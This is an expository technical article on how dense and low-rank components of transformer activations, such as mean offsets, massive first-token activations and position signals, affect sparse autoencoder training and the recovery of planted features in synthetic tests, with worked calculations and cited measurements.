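# Dense and low-rank components of transformer activations, and how they affect sparse autoencoder recovery

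## How synthetic tests of sparse autoencoders work and what a dense component is

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger model, usually a language model, as sums of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, train SAEs in the hope that each direction stands for one concept the model uses. They can't check this directly because nobody has the true list of concepts for a real model, so they often use synthetic tests instead. They build artificial activations out of directions chosen in advance, train an SAE on them, and count how many of those directions it finds.

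Most synthetic tests use activations made only of sparse components, each absent from the great majority of samples. Real activations also contain a constant offset, a few directions that hold most of the variance, and signals present in nearly every sample, such as a token's position in the text. The SAE has to reconstruct these too, and how it does so affects which sparse components it can recover.

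### Activations and superposition

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, that vector has 768 numbers. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its output to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation vector, written x below.

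*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail the picture of these vectors that SAEs rely on. In this picture, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents as a direction. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are almost perpendicular, so a model can store far more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Because the directions overlap slightly, one active feature makes many others look weakly present, which is called interference.

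Features that share dimensions interfere less when they are sparse, because few are present at once. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A two-dimensional toy model is weak evidence about language models, but it gives a reason to expect that dense signals will interfere more than sparse ones when they share dimensions.

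### The autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activation into a long list of mostly zero values, and a decoder, which turns that list back into an activation:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec = b_dec + Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

Each entry zⱼ of z belongs to one latent, a unit that the SAE learns. The latent's encoder vector (a row of W_enc) determines when it fires, and its decoder vector dⱼ (a column of W_dec) is the direction it then adds to the output. The bias b_dec is a fixed vector that the SAE subtracts before encoding and adds back after decoding. Some versions skip the subtraction, which makes no difference in principle because the encoder bias b_enc can absorb it. SAEs usually have many more latents than the activations have dimensions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used up to 16 million latents for GPT-4.

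Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² while the function σ, sometimes with an extra penalty, keeps most latents at zero. The number of latents active on a token is its L0. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the four usual ways of holding it down:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and adds to the loss a charge proportional to the sum of all latent values.
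- TopK keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others.
- JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, sets values below it to zero, and charges for the number of latents still active.

Only the L1 penalty increases with the size of a latent's value. Gao and colleagues consider this a defect because it biases every active value towards zero. It also matters when one direction in the data is very large, because the other three methods don't penalize the large values used to reconstruct that direction.

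The bias b_dec is the same for every token and is the only part of the output that does not count towards L0. It can therefore represent a constant dense signal without adding to L0, but any signal that varies between tokens has to pass through latents and uses up part of the sparsity budget wherever it is present. Latent values are also never negative, so a single latent can add its direction to the output but not subtract it, which makes it poorly suited to a signal that takes both signs.

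### The generator, without and with a dense part

A generator is the recipe for the synthetic activations. The purely sparse kind is one line:

x = Σᵢ aᵢ fᵢ

The fᵢ are planted features, directions that the experimenter fixes beforehand, and the aᵢ are coefficients that are zero on most samples and positive on the rest. An early test of this kind appeared in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, from the AI safety company Conjecture. The planted features were random directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, with some more frequent than others and some tending to fire together. An SAE with an L1 penalty recovered almost all of them, even when it had up to eight times as many latents as it needed. But results on a small language model looked different enough that the team planned to work out what changes to the toy data would reproduce them. Adding a dense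 component is one candidate.

Later generators used the same equation with different settings. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 512 features in 256 dimensions, with 36 active at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, packed features much more tightly, with 3,200 in 100 dimensions. For each sample, they switched each feature on or off at random and drew the strengths of the active ones from a log-normal distribution. In one version, each feature had a 0.625% chance of being on, so 20 were active on average. In the other, the chances ranged from about three in a million to about 6%, which is closer to the long tail of rare features seen in practice.

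To bring in the rest of a real activation, the generator needs three more terms:

x = μ + Vc + Σᵢ aᵢ fᵢ + ε

The vector μ is the same offset on every token. The mean of the data is μ plus the small average of the sparse sum, which is nonzero because the sum's coefficients are never negative. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) train SAEs on synthetic data with this kind of offset, concentrated in one dimension. They distinguish it from the better-known outliers in language models, which are spikes on individual tokens.

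In the term Vc, the columns of the matrix V are r perpendicular unit vectors, with r much smaller than the number of dimensions. The vector c holds r coefficients that change from token to token, so Vc always lies in the r-dimensional subspace that the columns span. Vc is a position signal if c depends on the token's position, and random variation within the subspace if c is random. The theoretical part of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses such a model, with one stable direction plus Gaussian variation spread evenly over several others.

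The last term, ε, is noise, usually small and equally strong in every direction. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes it in its model of activations. A few active latents cannot describe such noise, so it sets a minimum reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues found that including such a minimum substantially improved their fits of error against SAE size, and they suggest unstructured noise in the activations as one possible reason.

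Taking the dot product of x with one planted feature shows how the new terms reach the sparse ones. Suppose an encoder vector already points exactly along fᵢ. Before any bias or threshold, it measures

fᵢ·x = aᵢ + Σₖ≠ᵢ aₖ (fₖ·fᵢ) + fᵢ·μ + fᵢ·Vc + fᵢ·ε

The first term is the coefficient it should output. The second is interference from superposition, which also occurs in the purely sparse generator. The other terms are absent from that generator, and they vanish only if the planted feature is perpendicular to both the offset and the subspace, which is almost never true of a random planted feature.

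### Density, rank and variance

Density, rank and variance are different properties of a component of an activation. Density is how often the component is non-zero, rank is how many dimensions it spans, and variance is how much it spreads the activations around their mean. Papers often use "dense", "low-rank" and "dominant" as though they meant the same thing. From here on, a dense component is one that is non-zero on most tokens, and a low-rank component is one that stays within a few dimensions, whether or not it is dense.

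A small calculation shows how they differ. The activations have 768 dimensions and contain 2,000 random features, each present on 1% of tokens with a coefficient of 2.25, so about 20 are active at once. They also contain an offset of length 30, a Gaussian signal with standard deviation 2 along each of five directions, and a spike of length 300 along one further direction. The spike appears only on the first token of every 100-token text, so p = 0.01 and its variance is p(1 − p) times its squared length, or 0.01 × 0.99 × 90,000 = 891. The last column gives the typical size of each component's contribution to fᵢ·x, based on the typical cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions, which is 1/√768, or about 0.036.

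| Component | Tokens where it is non-zero | Dimensions | Variance | Share of variance | Typical overlap with a planted feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 1.1 |
| Gaussian signal | 100% | 5 | 20 | 2% | 0.16 |
| First-token spike | 1% | 1 | 891 | 88% | 10.8, on first tokens only |
| Planted features | 1% each | up to 768 together | 100 | 10% | 0.36 (from all the others) |

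The spike accounts for 88% of the variance but is as rare as a planted feature. The offset is present on every token and has no variance, yet unless a bias cancels it, it disturbs an encoder aligned with a planted feature three times as much as the other planted features do. The Gaussian signal is dense but barely disturbs such an encoder, although an SAE would still need active latents on every token to reconstruct it.

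The standard tools therefore identify different components. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the activations vary most around their mean. This direction is the first principal component, or PC1, and here it would be the spike. Counting how often each component is present would identify the offset and the Gaussian signal but miss the spike.

Real models show the same split. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that PC1 held 96.7% of the variance in a middle layer of GPT-2, but only 3.9% when they left out the first position of each text. In an early layer of Qwen3-8B-Base, discarding the 0.8% of tokens with extremely long vectors cut PC1's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. In both cases, a few tokens account for nearly all of PC1's dominance, so its high variance is not enough to call it dense.

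A sparse feature can also have a rank greater than one. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) models an activation as a few active features that can each occupy a subspace of several dimensions. Such a feature is rarely active and low-rank, but no single direction describes it.

### Scoring recovery

With planted features in hand, there are several ways to say how well an SAE did. The oldest in this literature is mean maximum cosine similarity, which Conjecture used:

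MMCS = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

The score is the average, over the N planted features, of the cosine between each feature and the decoder direction closest to it. A score of 1 means that the dictionary contains an exact copy of every planted feature. The score is unaffected by latents that are not the best match for any planted feature, and one latent can be the best match for several. Random directions also score well above 0. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest one to any given planted feature has a cosine of about a third. For this reason, some researchers prefer to count the features whose best cosine exceeds a threshold such as 0.8.

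Matched correlation prevents double counting by pairing each latent with at most one planted feature. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) computes the absolute cosine between every latent and every planted feature, uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, and averages over the pairs. If the SAE has fewer latents than there are planted features, the unmatched features do not lower its score. Because the metric uses the absolute value, a latent pointing directly away from a planted feature gets the maximum score, even though it could never reconstruct that feature because its activation cannot be negative.

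Both of those scores compare only directions. The F1 of firing measures whether a latent is active at the right times. Each latent is paired with a planted feature (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the one with the highest absolute cosine). Precision P is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall R is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), averaged over latents. A latent that fires on every token, paired with a feature present on 1% of them, has perfect recall, a precision of 0.01 and an F1 of about 0.02. A latent that has learned a dense component therefore scores close to zero, even if it tracks that component accurately.

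The fraction of variance unexplained needs no planted features, so it also works on real models:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here E is the average over tokens and x̄ is the mean activation. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than answering with the mean every time. Many papers report explained variance, which is 1 − FVU. The denominator leaves out the offset, but the numerator does not forgive an SAE that fails to rebuild it: in the example above, missing the offset entirely would add 900 to the error against a total variance of about 1,011. The spike distorts the score in the other direction. An SAE that rebuilt the offset and the spike perfectly and only half the variance of everything else would have an FVU of 0.06, which sounds excellent. Delisle and Tan therefore also compute a content FVU, the same ratio after removing the PC1 direction from both the error and the variance.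 In the example it would be about 0.5. If w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, the two are related by

FVU = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_content

An SAE can reconstruct data well without recovering its features, even when the data has no dense component. When Korznikov and colleagues gave all their features the same frequency, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but matched only 3 of the 3,200 features at a cosine above 0.8. With unequal frequencies, all four SAE designs they tried explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Conjecture's much better results came from data with two features per dimension rather than 32. A low recovery score on data with a dense component is therefore hard to interpret without the score of the same SAE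 on the same planted features with the dense component removed.

### Two questions

The first question is how well SAEs recover planted sparse features when an offset, a dominant direction or a dense subspace shares the space with them. It can in principle have an exact answer, because the experimenter controls every term of the generator.

The second concerns SAEs trained on real models, where some latents fire far more often than intended. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, found that such latents made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary in an SAE with 131,000 latents, which is fewer than 80. But they use a disproportionate share of the sparsity budget. A latent that fires on 30% of tokens adds 0.3 to the average L0,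 as much as 300 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found dense latents less interpretable than other latents, and more common in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs than in the older Gated SAEs.

Whether a synthetic generator should include dense components depends on whether dense latents reflect dense signals in the model's activations or are produced by SAE training. If training produces them, a purely sparse generator is a fair model of the data, and the remedy is a better SAE. If the activations do contain dense signals, a purely sparse generator omits part of what an SAE must handle, and a penalty that suppresses dense latents may discard information the model uses.

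## Dense and low-rank signals measured in real transformer activations

Researchers can look for most terms of the fuller generator directly in a model's activations before training an SAE. The measurements are surprisingly sensitive to which tokens are sampled, because a few activation vectors with very large norms can dominate both the mean and the variance.

### The mean offset

Simon and colleagues measure the offset with a ratio they call outlier severity:

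γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

Here μ is the mean activation vector and σ is the vector of standard deviations, one per dimension. Since ‖σ‖² is the total variance, the average squared length of an activation is ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖², and the mean accounts for γ²/(1 + γ²) of it. This fraction is 50% at γ = 1, 98.5% at γ = 8 and 99.6% at γ = 15.

They computed γ at 454 combinations of model and layer across 19 models of text, images, proteins and DNA, using 10 million tokens per model. They measured it because a high γ leaves many latents dead from the start of training. GPT-2 has a γ below 1. The protein model ESM3 reaches about 8 in layer 24 and about 15 in layer 9, and the protein-structure model AlphaFold3 also reaches about 15. The language models were GPT-2, two sizes of Pythia and two of ModernBERT, so the survey doesn't cover Llama, Qwen or Gemma, the models on which most current SAEs run.

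γ is computed after LayerNorm has rescaled every token to the same length. Without this step, γ in the previous section's example is only about 0.95, because the first-token spike supplies most of the variance. With it, γ rises to about 2.5, which better describes the other 99% of tokens. In real models, the rescaling multiplies γ by a median of 1.1 across the layers of ESM3 and 2.5 across those of GPT-2, and by as much as 16.9 in one layer of the vision model DINOv3-7B.

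γ is a ratio, so it does not measure absolute size. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 have the same γ, but the mean vector has a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and about 500 in the ESM3 layer.

In the models with high γ, the offset is concentrated in a few dimensions that take a large, nearly constant value on every token. Their high mean and low variance across tokens distinguish them from spike dimensions, which take ordinary values on almost all tokens and enormous values on a few.

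Spikes can also distort the mean. In four of the 19 models (two versions of DINOv3 and both versions of ModernBERT), Simon and colleagues found that a small fraction of tokens with very long activation vectors made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. In three of the four, the mean also pointed in a different direction, with a cosine similarity to the median of only 0.29 to 0.72. A large mean is therefore weak evidence that a typical token has an offset, and the geometric median is the safer estimate.

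### A single direction with most of the variance

A constant offset contributes nothing to PC1, but PC1 still accounts for nearly all the activation variance in most of the language models that Delisle and Tan examined. They used middle-layer activations on Wikipedia paragraphs of up to 128 tokens. PC1's share of the variance was 0.999 in Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.970 in GPT-2, 0.969 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.964 in Pythia-1.4B, 0.781 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.700 in Gemma-2-9B.

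The share also changes with depth. In Pythia-160M it is 5% in the embeddings, 21% after the second layer, 59% after the third and 93% after the fourth. It stays above 87% for the next five layers, falls to 45% in the second-to-last and ends at 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the same network it never exceeds about 5%, so training produces the dominant direction.

The cause is massive activations, which are extreme values in a few dimensions on a few tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through Llama and Qwen models. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. One or two early feed-forward blocks add the extreme values to the residual stream. The values stay there until one or a few blocks near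 the end cancel them by adding values of the same size and opposite sign. The blocks in between change those dimensions by amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 56 blocks, the 8th and 10th add the values and the 54th and 55th cancel them.

Their account of the early blocks also explains why the result is a single direction. On the tokens concerned, a feed-forward block's output in dimension k is close to a quadratic function of its input h:

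F(h)ₖ ≈ hᵀSₖh ≈ λₖ(s·h)²

Here Sₖ is a symmetric matrix computed from the block's weights, λₖ is its largest eigenvalue and s is the matching eigenvector. The second approximation holds only in the few dimensions where one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, and all of those dimensions share nearly the same s. When a token's input points along s, the activations in these dimensions all become extreme together, in proportions fixed by the λₖ. The added vector therefore has almost the same direction every time, which makes it a rank-one component.

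The model uses these tokens as attention sinks. An attention head has to distribute a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can attend to, even when none of them is useful, and many heads put the surplus on an uninformative token, usually the first. Massive activations make such a token easy to find. Each block first normalises its input, and a vector dominated by a few huge entries looks nearly the same after normalisation whatever the token was, so heads can use it like a fixed parameter. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites earlier work in which massive activations did not form when the architecture had explicit bias parameters in attention.

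Removing the signal badly damaged a trained model. Delisle and Tan deleted the PC1 part from the output of one early feed-forward block in Qwen-2.5-7B, the block that is 8th in the count above. The model's cross-entropy, its average prediction error, rose from 2.58 to 10.11, while deleting a random direction changed it by 0.001. Other transformers may not need a direction like this. Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed the architecture or the training to suppress either massive activations or attention sinks separately, without hurting language modelling. They conclude that the two occur together largely because of where current models place their normalisation.

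Results are similar in vision models. In DINOv2, PC1 holds 96% of the variance across image patches. Delisle and Tan measured only 4% in a version trained with registers, which are extra blank tokens that the network can use as scratch space. They also got 4% from the original network by redirecting the output of 50 neurons into one added token.

### How many tokens carry it

If PC1 reflected a dense signal, leaving out a few tokens would hardly change its share. Delisle and Tan recomputed the share without the first position of each text, then also without special tokens such as BOS, which marks the start of a text in some models.

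| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS added | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

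Llama with its BOS marker shows the same pattern as GPT-2, where the dominant direction belongs to the first token and nearly vanishes without it. In Gemma-2-2B, the dominant direction depends on the BOS marker. Measurements on Llama need care with set-up, because the figure rises from 3% to 91% when the BOS marker is missing from the input.

Qwen and Pythia look at first like evidence for a dense signal, because PC1 stays dominant after the first position is gone. But the token counts rule this out. Delisle and Tan found that tokens with very long vectors make up 1.4% of the total in GPT-2, 1.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.9% in Pythia-1.4B. Suppose a spike of length S appears on a fraction p of tokens, and everything else has variance V. PC1's share is then

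w₁ = p(1 − p)S² / (p(1 − p)S² + V)

Solving for S with the measured p and w₁ gives a spike about 47 times √V in GPT-2 and about 220 times √V in Qwen-2.5-7B. First positions are about 1.3% of the tokens in this test. If all of them carry the spike in Qwen, dropping them leaves it on about 0.6% of the remaining tokens. The formula then predicts a share of 99.7%, which matches the test result. So PC1 survives in Qwen because spikes also occur later in the text and are so long that very few are enough to preserve it. The Qwen3-8B-Base result in the previous section is consistent with this.

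The formula also explains why PC1's share depends on text length. If the number of spikes per text stays about the same, spikes make up a smaller fraction of the tokens in longer texts. In Pythia-160M, the share was 88% in chunks of 128 tokens, 67% at 512 and 33% at 2,049. The longest chunks are about 16 times as long as the shortest, and dividing p by 16 predicts a share of 31%, close to the measured 33%. Shares of variance are therefore hard to compare without knowing the text lengths, and a generator set to match GPT-2's 97% is matching a figure that partly reflects the short paragraphs used to measure it.

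The spike becomes dense only when the activations are centred. The mean contains p·S of the spike direction, so subtracting it shifts every ordinary token by that amount in the opposite direction. This shift is about 0.7√V in GPT-2 and about 4√V in Qwen-2.5-7B, where it is larger than everything else on an ordinary token combined. If an SAE receives activations centred on the arithmetic mean, 98% of tokens therefore have a constant offset that was absent from the model's original activations, unless the SAE's own bias cancels it.

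Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 coefficient with the overall average, which raised the cross-entropy from 3.93 to 4.73 in GPT-2 and from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B. When they instead used the average for the token's position, the loss was almost exactly the same as with the original coefficients. In these two models the coefficient therefore depends, for practical purposes, only on position and not on the content of the text. In Qwen-2.5-7B, using the position average still raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44, as one would expect if some of its spikes fall at different positions in different texts.

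Some models have a low-rank structure that goes beyond one direction. Simon and colleagues measure it by the effective rank,

exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the share of variance on the i-th principal component. It equals the number of dimensions when all components are equal and 1 when a single component has everything. They compute it after LayerNorm, so that very long tokens can't dominate. In layer 11 of GPT-2 it is 46% of the 768 dimensions, or about 350. In the DNA model Evo1 it is about 3 out of 4,096, and four components hold 99% of the variance. The first layers of ESM3 and DINOv3-7B are also below 2% of their dimensions. Nobody has counted how many tokens carry these components, and equal token lengths don't settle the matter, because a few tokens can still dominate the variance if all the others are nearly identical. The outputs of attention blocks, taken before they join the residual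 stream, are low-rank too, though much less severely.

### Position and context

A token's position is a better candidate for a dense signal, since every token has one. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, separate it from the rest by averaging. For the token at position t of text c, they write the activation as

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

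The global mean μ is the average activation over all texts and positions. The position mean pos(t) is the average over all texts at position t, minus μ. The context mean ctx(c) is the average over all positions in text c, also minus μ. The remainder, resid(c, t), includes most of what is specific to the individual token. The split needs no training, and the four parts sum exactly to the original activation.

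They applied it to GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2, using texts of 512 tokens and leaving out the first token, the largest source of spikes. Plotted in order, the position means trace a smooth curve, often a spiral, through a small part of the space. They estimated its dimension by counting the singular values that stand out from noise, which gave averages between about 9 and 13 in all four models. Most of the variation is in fewer directions. The stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest, is about 1.9 through most of GPT-2. The curve barely depends on the text. GPT-2 has about the same rank on computer code as on web pages, and BLOOM has the same rank on random tokens as on ordinary text.

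The strength of the position signal depends on the architecture. Song and Zhong measure it as the ratio of the largest singular value of the position means to that of the centred activations. On web text, this ratio averages 0.84 across the layers of GPT-2 and 0.78 in BERT, but 0.30 in BLOOM and 0.14 in Llama 2. GPT-2 and BERT add a learned position vector to every token at the input, whereas BLOOM and Llama 2 introduce position only through attention. In GPT-2, the ratio is close to 1 in the early layers, 0.98 in the middle and below 0.1 at the end, where the activations are used only to predict the next token.

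This ratio compares only the strongest direction of each, so it is not a share of variance. In the middle of GPT-2, PC1 holds 3.9% of the variance when the first position is excluded. Multiplying this by the squared ratio, 0.98², gives the position variance along its strongest direction, and multiplying that by the stable rank of 1.9 gives the total position variance, about 7% of all variance. Delisle and Tan measured the 3.9% on different texts, so the result is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It still suggests that position in GPT-2 is a modest component compared with the spike, but a large one compared with any single sparse feature.

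The same estimate is unreliable for Llama 2, where the stable rank is 1.00 in most layers and the ratio barely changes from the first layer to the eighth. A smooth curve has a stable rank that low only if it is almost a straight line. Massive activations at early positions are a likelier explanation, since they would remain after the first token is removed and be included in the position means.

Newer work confirms that recent models encode position in their activations, but does not measure how much of the activation variance it accounts for. Delisle and Tan trained linear regressions to predict the logarithm of a token's position from its middle-layer activation. The full activation explained 91% to 99% of the variation in log position in every model they tested, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. With PC1 removed, it still explained 95% in Qwen, 83% in GPT-2 and 68% in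 Gemma-2-9B, the lowest result. PC1 alone never explained more than 26%. Most of the position signal is therefore separate from the massive activations, and a generator that includes only one dominant direction will miss it.

The same regressions also recovered two other quantities that are defined on every token. With PC1 removed, the activations explained 92% to 94% of the variation in how common the current token is, and 60% to 78% of the variation in how uncertain the model is about the next token. Because a regression can pick up a signal with very little variance, these results show that the activations contain this information, but not how much of their variance it accounts for.

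The recovery of sparse features also depends on how much the position subspace overlaps with everything else. In GPT-2, Song and Zhong found a typical cosine of about 0.05 between position means and context means, below the 0.1 or so they give as a random baseline. The cosine was also about 0.05 in BERT, but 0.16 in BLOOM and 0.19 in Llama 2. If sparse features behave like context means, a generator with random planted features makes position interfere with them more than it does in GPT-2 and less than it does in Llama 2. This assumption is very uncertain, because a context mean averages over a whole text and nobody has measured the overlap for individual features.

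Whether the context means count as dense depends on how one describes them. Each is present on every token of its text, so it is dense by the definition used here. But the means cluster by document. In GPT-2, their average cosine is 0.44 within a cluster and 0.10 between clusters. One could equally describe the means as sums of topic features, each active throughout a few texts and absent from the rest. An SAE could represent these features with latents that fire rarely overall, which it could not do for position.

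### The signals side by side

The table gives each signal's density, rank and share of variance in the residual stream. The 7% for position is the estimate above.

| Signal | Tokens where it is present | Rank | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean offset | All, unless long tokens distort the mean | 1 | 0% (but 98.5% of squared length at γ = 8) |
| Massive activations | 1.4–2.9% in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and Pythia-1.4B | About 1 | Nearly all of PC1's share: 97% in GPT-2, 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, on short texts |
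| Concentrated variance in Evo1 | Not measured | About 3 | 99% in four components |
| Position | All | About 9–13 | About 7% in GPT-2; not measured elsewhere |
| Context mean | All tokens of a text | Not measured | Not measured |
| Token frequency | All | Not measured | Not measured |
| Uncertainty about the next token | All | Not measured | Not measured |

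## A constant mean offset: dead latents and slow recovery

A large mean offset can leave most of an SAE's latents dead, meaning that they never fire on any input. Yet the offset should be the easiest of these signals for an SAE to handle, since the bias b_dec can absorb it without using any latents. Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with identical settings on a range of models and found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3. Most latents were dead before the first training step, although the researchers had expected large offsets to disrupt training gradually.

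### Why latents start dead

At the start of training, the biases are zero and each encoder vector wᵢ is a random unit vector. The pre-activation of a latent is the value that the encoder computes before the ReLU or TopK step. Here it is simply wᵢ·x, which splits into two parts:

wᵢ·x = wᵢ·μ + wᵢ·(x − μ)

The shift, wᵢ·μ, is the same for every token, while the signal, wᵢ·(x − μ), depends on the token's content. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. An encoder vector with an entry of +0.01 in that dimension has a shift of +10, far more than a typical signal, so the latent fires on every token. If the entry is −0.01, the shift is −10 and the latent never fires. Only latents whose encoder vectors are nearly perpendicular to the mean respond to the content of the text.

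Simon and colleagues describe two ways a latent can be dead. It is dead by ReLU if its shift is so negative that no token's signal can raise its pre-activation above zero. It is dead by TopK if its pre-activation is sometimes positive but never among the k largest on any token. Either way, its output is always zero, so no gradient reaches its encoder weights and it cannot move to a better direction by itself.

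### The share of latents that start dead

The initial fraction of dead latents follows from the fact that, when the number of dimensions d is large, the dot product of a random unit vector with a fixed vector v is approximately Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖v‖/√d. Across latents, the shifts therefore have a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d. The average squared length of x − μ is ‖σ‖², so the signals have a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d. The shifts are therefore about γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖ times as spread out as the signals, and this ratio doesn't depend on d.

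A latent with a negative shift needs only one token with a large enough signal to escape death. Among N independent Gaussian signals, the expected number above C standard deviations is N(1 − Φ(C)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Setting this number to 1 gives C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), which is 4.26 for 100,000 tokens. The choice of N matters little, since C is 3.72 for 10,000 tokens and 4.75 for a million. A latent is then dead by ReLU if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts gives the probability:

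P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

In a TopK SAE, a latent has to do more than exceed zero. When the offset is large, the shifts largely determine the ranking of the latents, so nearly the same k latents come out on top for every token. To join them, a latent must exceed the shift that only k of the n latents surpass. This threshold is t_k‖μ‖/√d, with t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n). Repeating the argument with this threshold in place of zero gives

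P(dead by TopK) ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

This second probability also covers the latents that are dead by ReLU, because a latent that is never positive cannot reach a positive threshold. With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42, and the formulas give these values:

| γ | C/γ | Dead by ReLU | All dead latents in a TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.26 | 0.001% | 3% (approximation fails) |
| 5 | 0.85 | 20% | 94% |
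| 20 | 0.21 | 42% | 98.6% |
| Very large | 0 | 50% | 99.2% |

The 99.2% in the last row is 1 − k/n, the fraction of latents that are dead when the same k = 64 latents fire on every token.

An offset also makes some latents fire on every token, because their shift is positive and too large for any token to cancel. By symmetry, these are as common as latents whose shift is too negative for them ever to fire. Without the TopK step, at γ = 5, about 20% of latents never fire, 20% always fire and 60% depend on the input. At γ = 20, only 17% depend on the input. An SAE that starts from uncentred data can therefore contain very dense latents that reflect only the offset.

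In synthetic tests, Simon and colleagues found that the TopK formula is accurate when γ is above about 3. At lower values, the signals can change the order of the latents from one token to the next, and the threshold is higher than the formula assumes. On a given token, the pre-activations of random latents have a standard deviation of ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖² is about ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖². Using this length for the threshold replaces t_k with t_k√(1 + 1/γ²). This correction raises the estimate from 3% to about 20% at γ = 1, but makes almost no difference at γ = 5, where the estimate becomes 95%.

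Two further tests support the idea that the ratio γ determines the initial death rate. Simon and colleagues varied the number of latents from 10 to 100 times the input dimension and k from 5 to 100, and death increased with γ in every combination. They then held the offset fixed and changed the variance, which gave the same curves. The offset's distribution over dimensions should not matter either, because the formulas use only its length, so one dimension with a mean of 1,000 should have the same effect as ten dimensions with means of about 316 each.

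### Planted features with an offset

They also use synthetic data to test how the offset affects recovery. The generator is the purely sparse one with a constant offset added. The activations have 50 dimensions, and the 100 planted features are random unit vectors. Each sample activates exactly five features, picked at random. Each active coefficient is 0.5 plus the absolute value of a standard normal draw, so it averages 1.3. The offset is nonzero in only one dimension, and they adjust its size to get values of γ between about 1 and 50. By default, the SAE has 100 latents and k = 5, so it has exactly one latent per planted feature and none left for anything else.

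With these coefficients, ‖σ‖ is about 3.1, so γ = 40 requires an offset of about 125. The typical overlap of this offset with a planted feature, fᵢ·μ, is 125/√50, or about 18. An encoder vector aligned with the feature would therefore receive a constant input about 14 times as large as the coefficient it is meant to detect. For these settings t_k is 1.64, and the TopK formula predicts that 94% of latents start dead, leaving about six live latents for 100 planted features.

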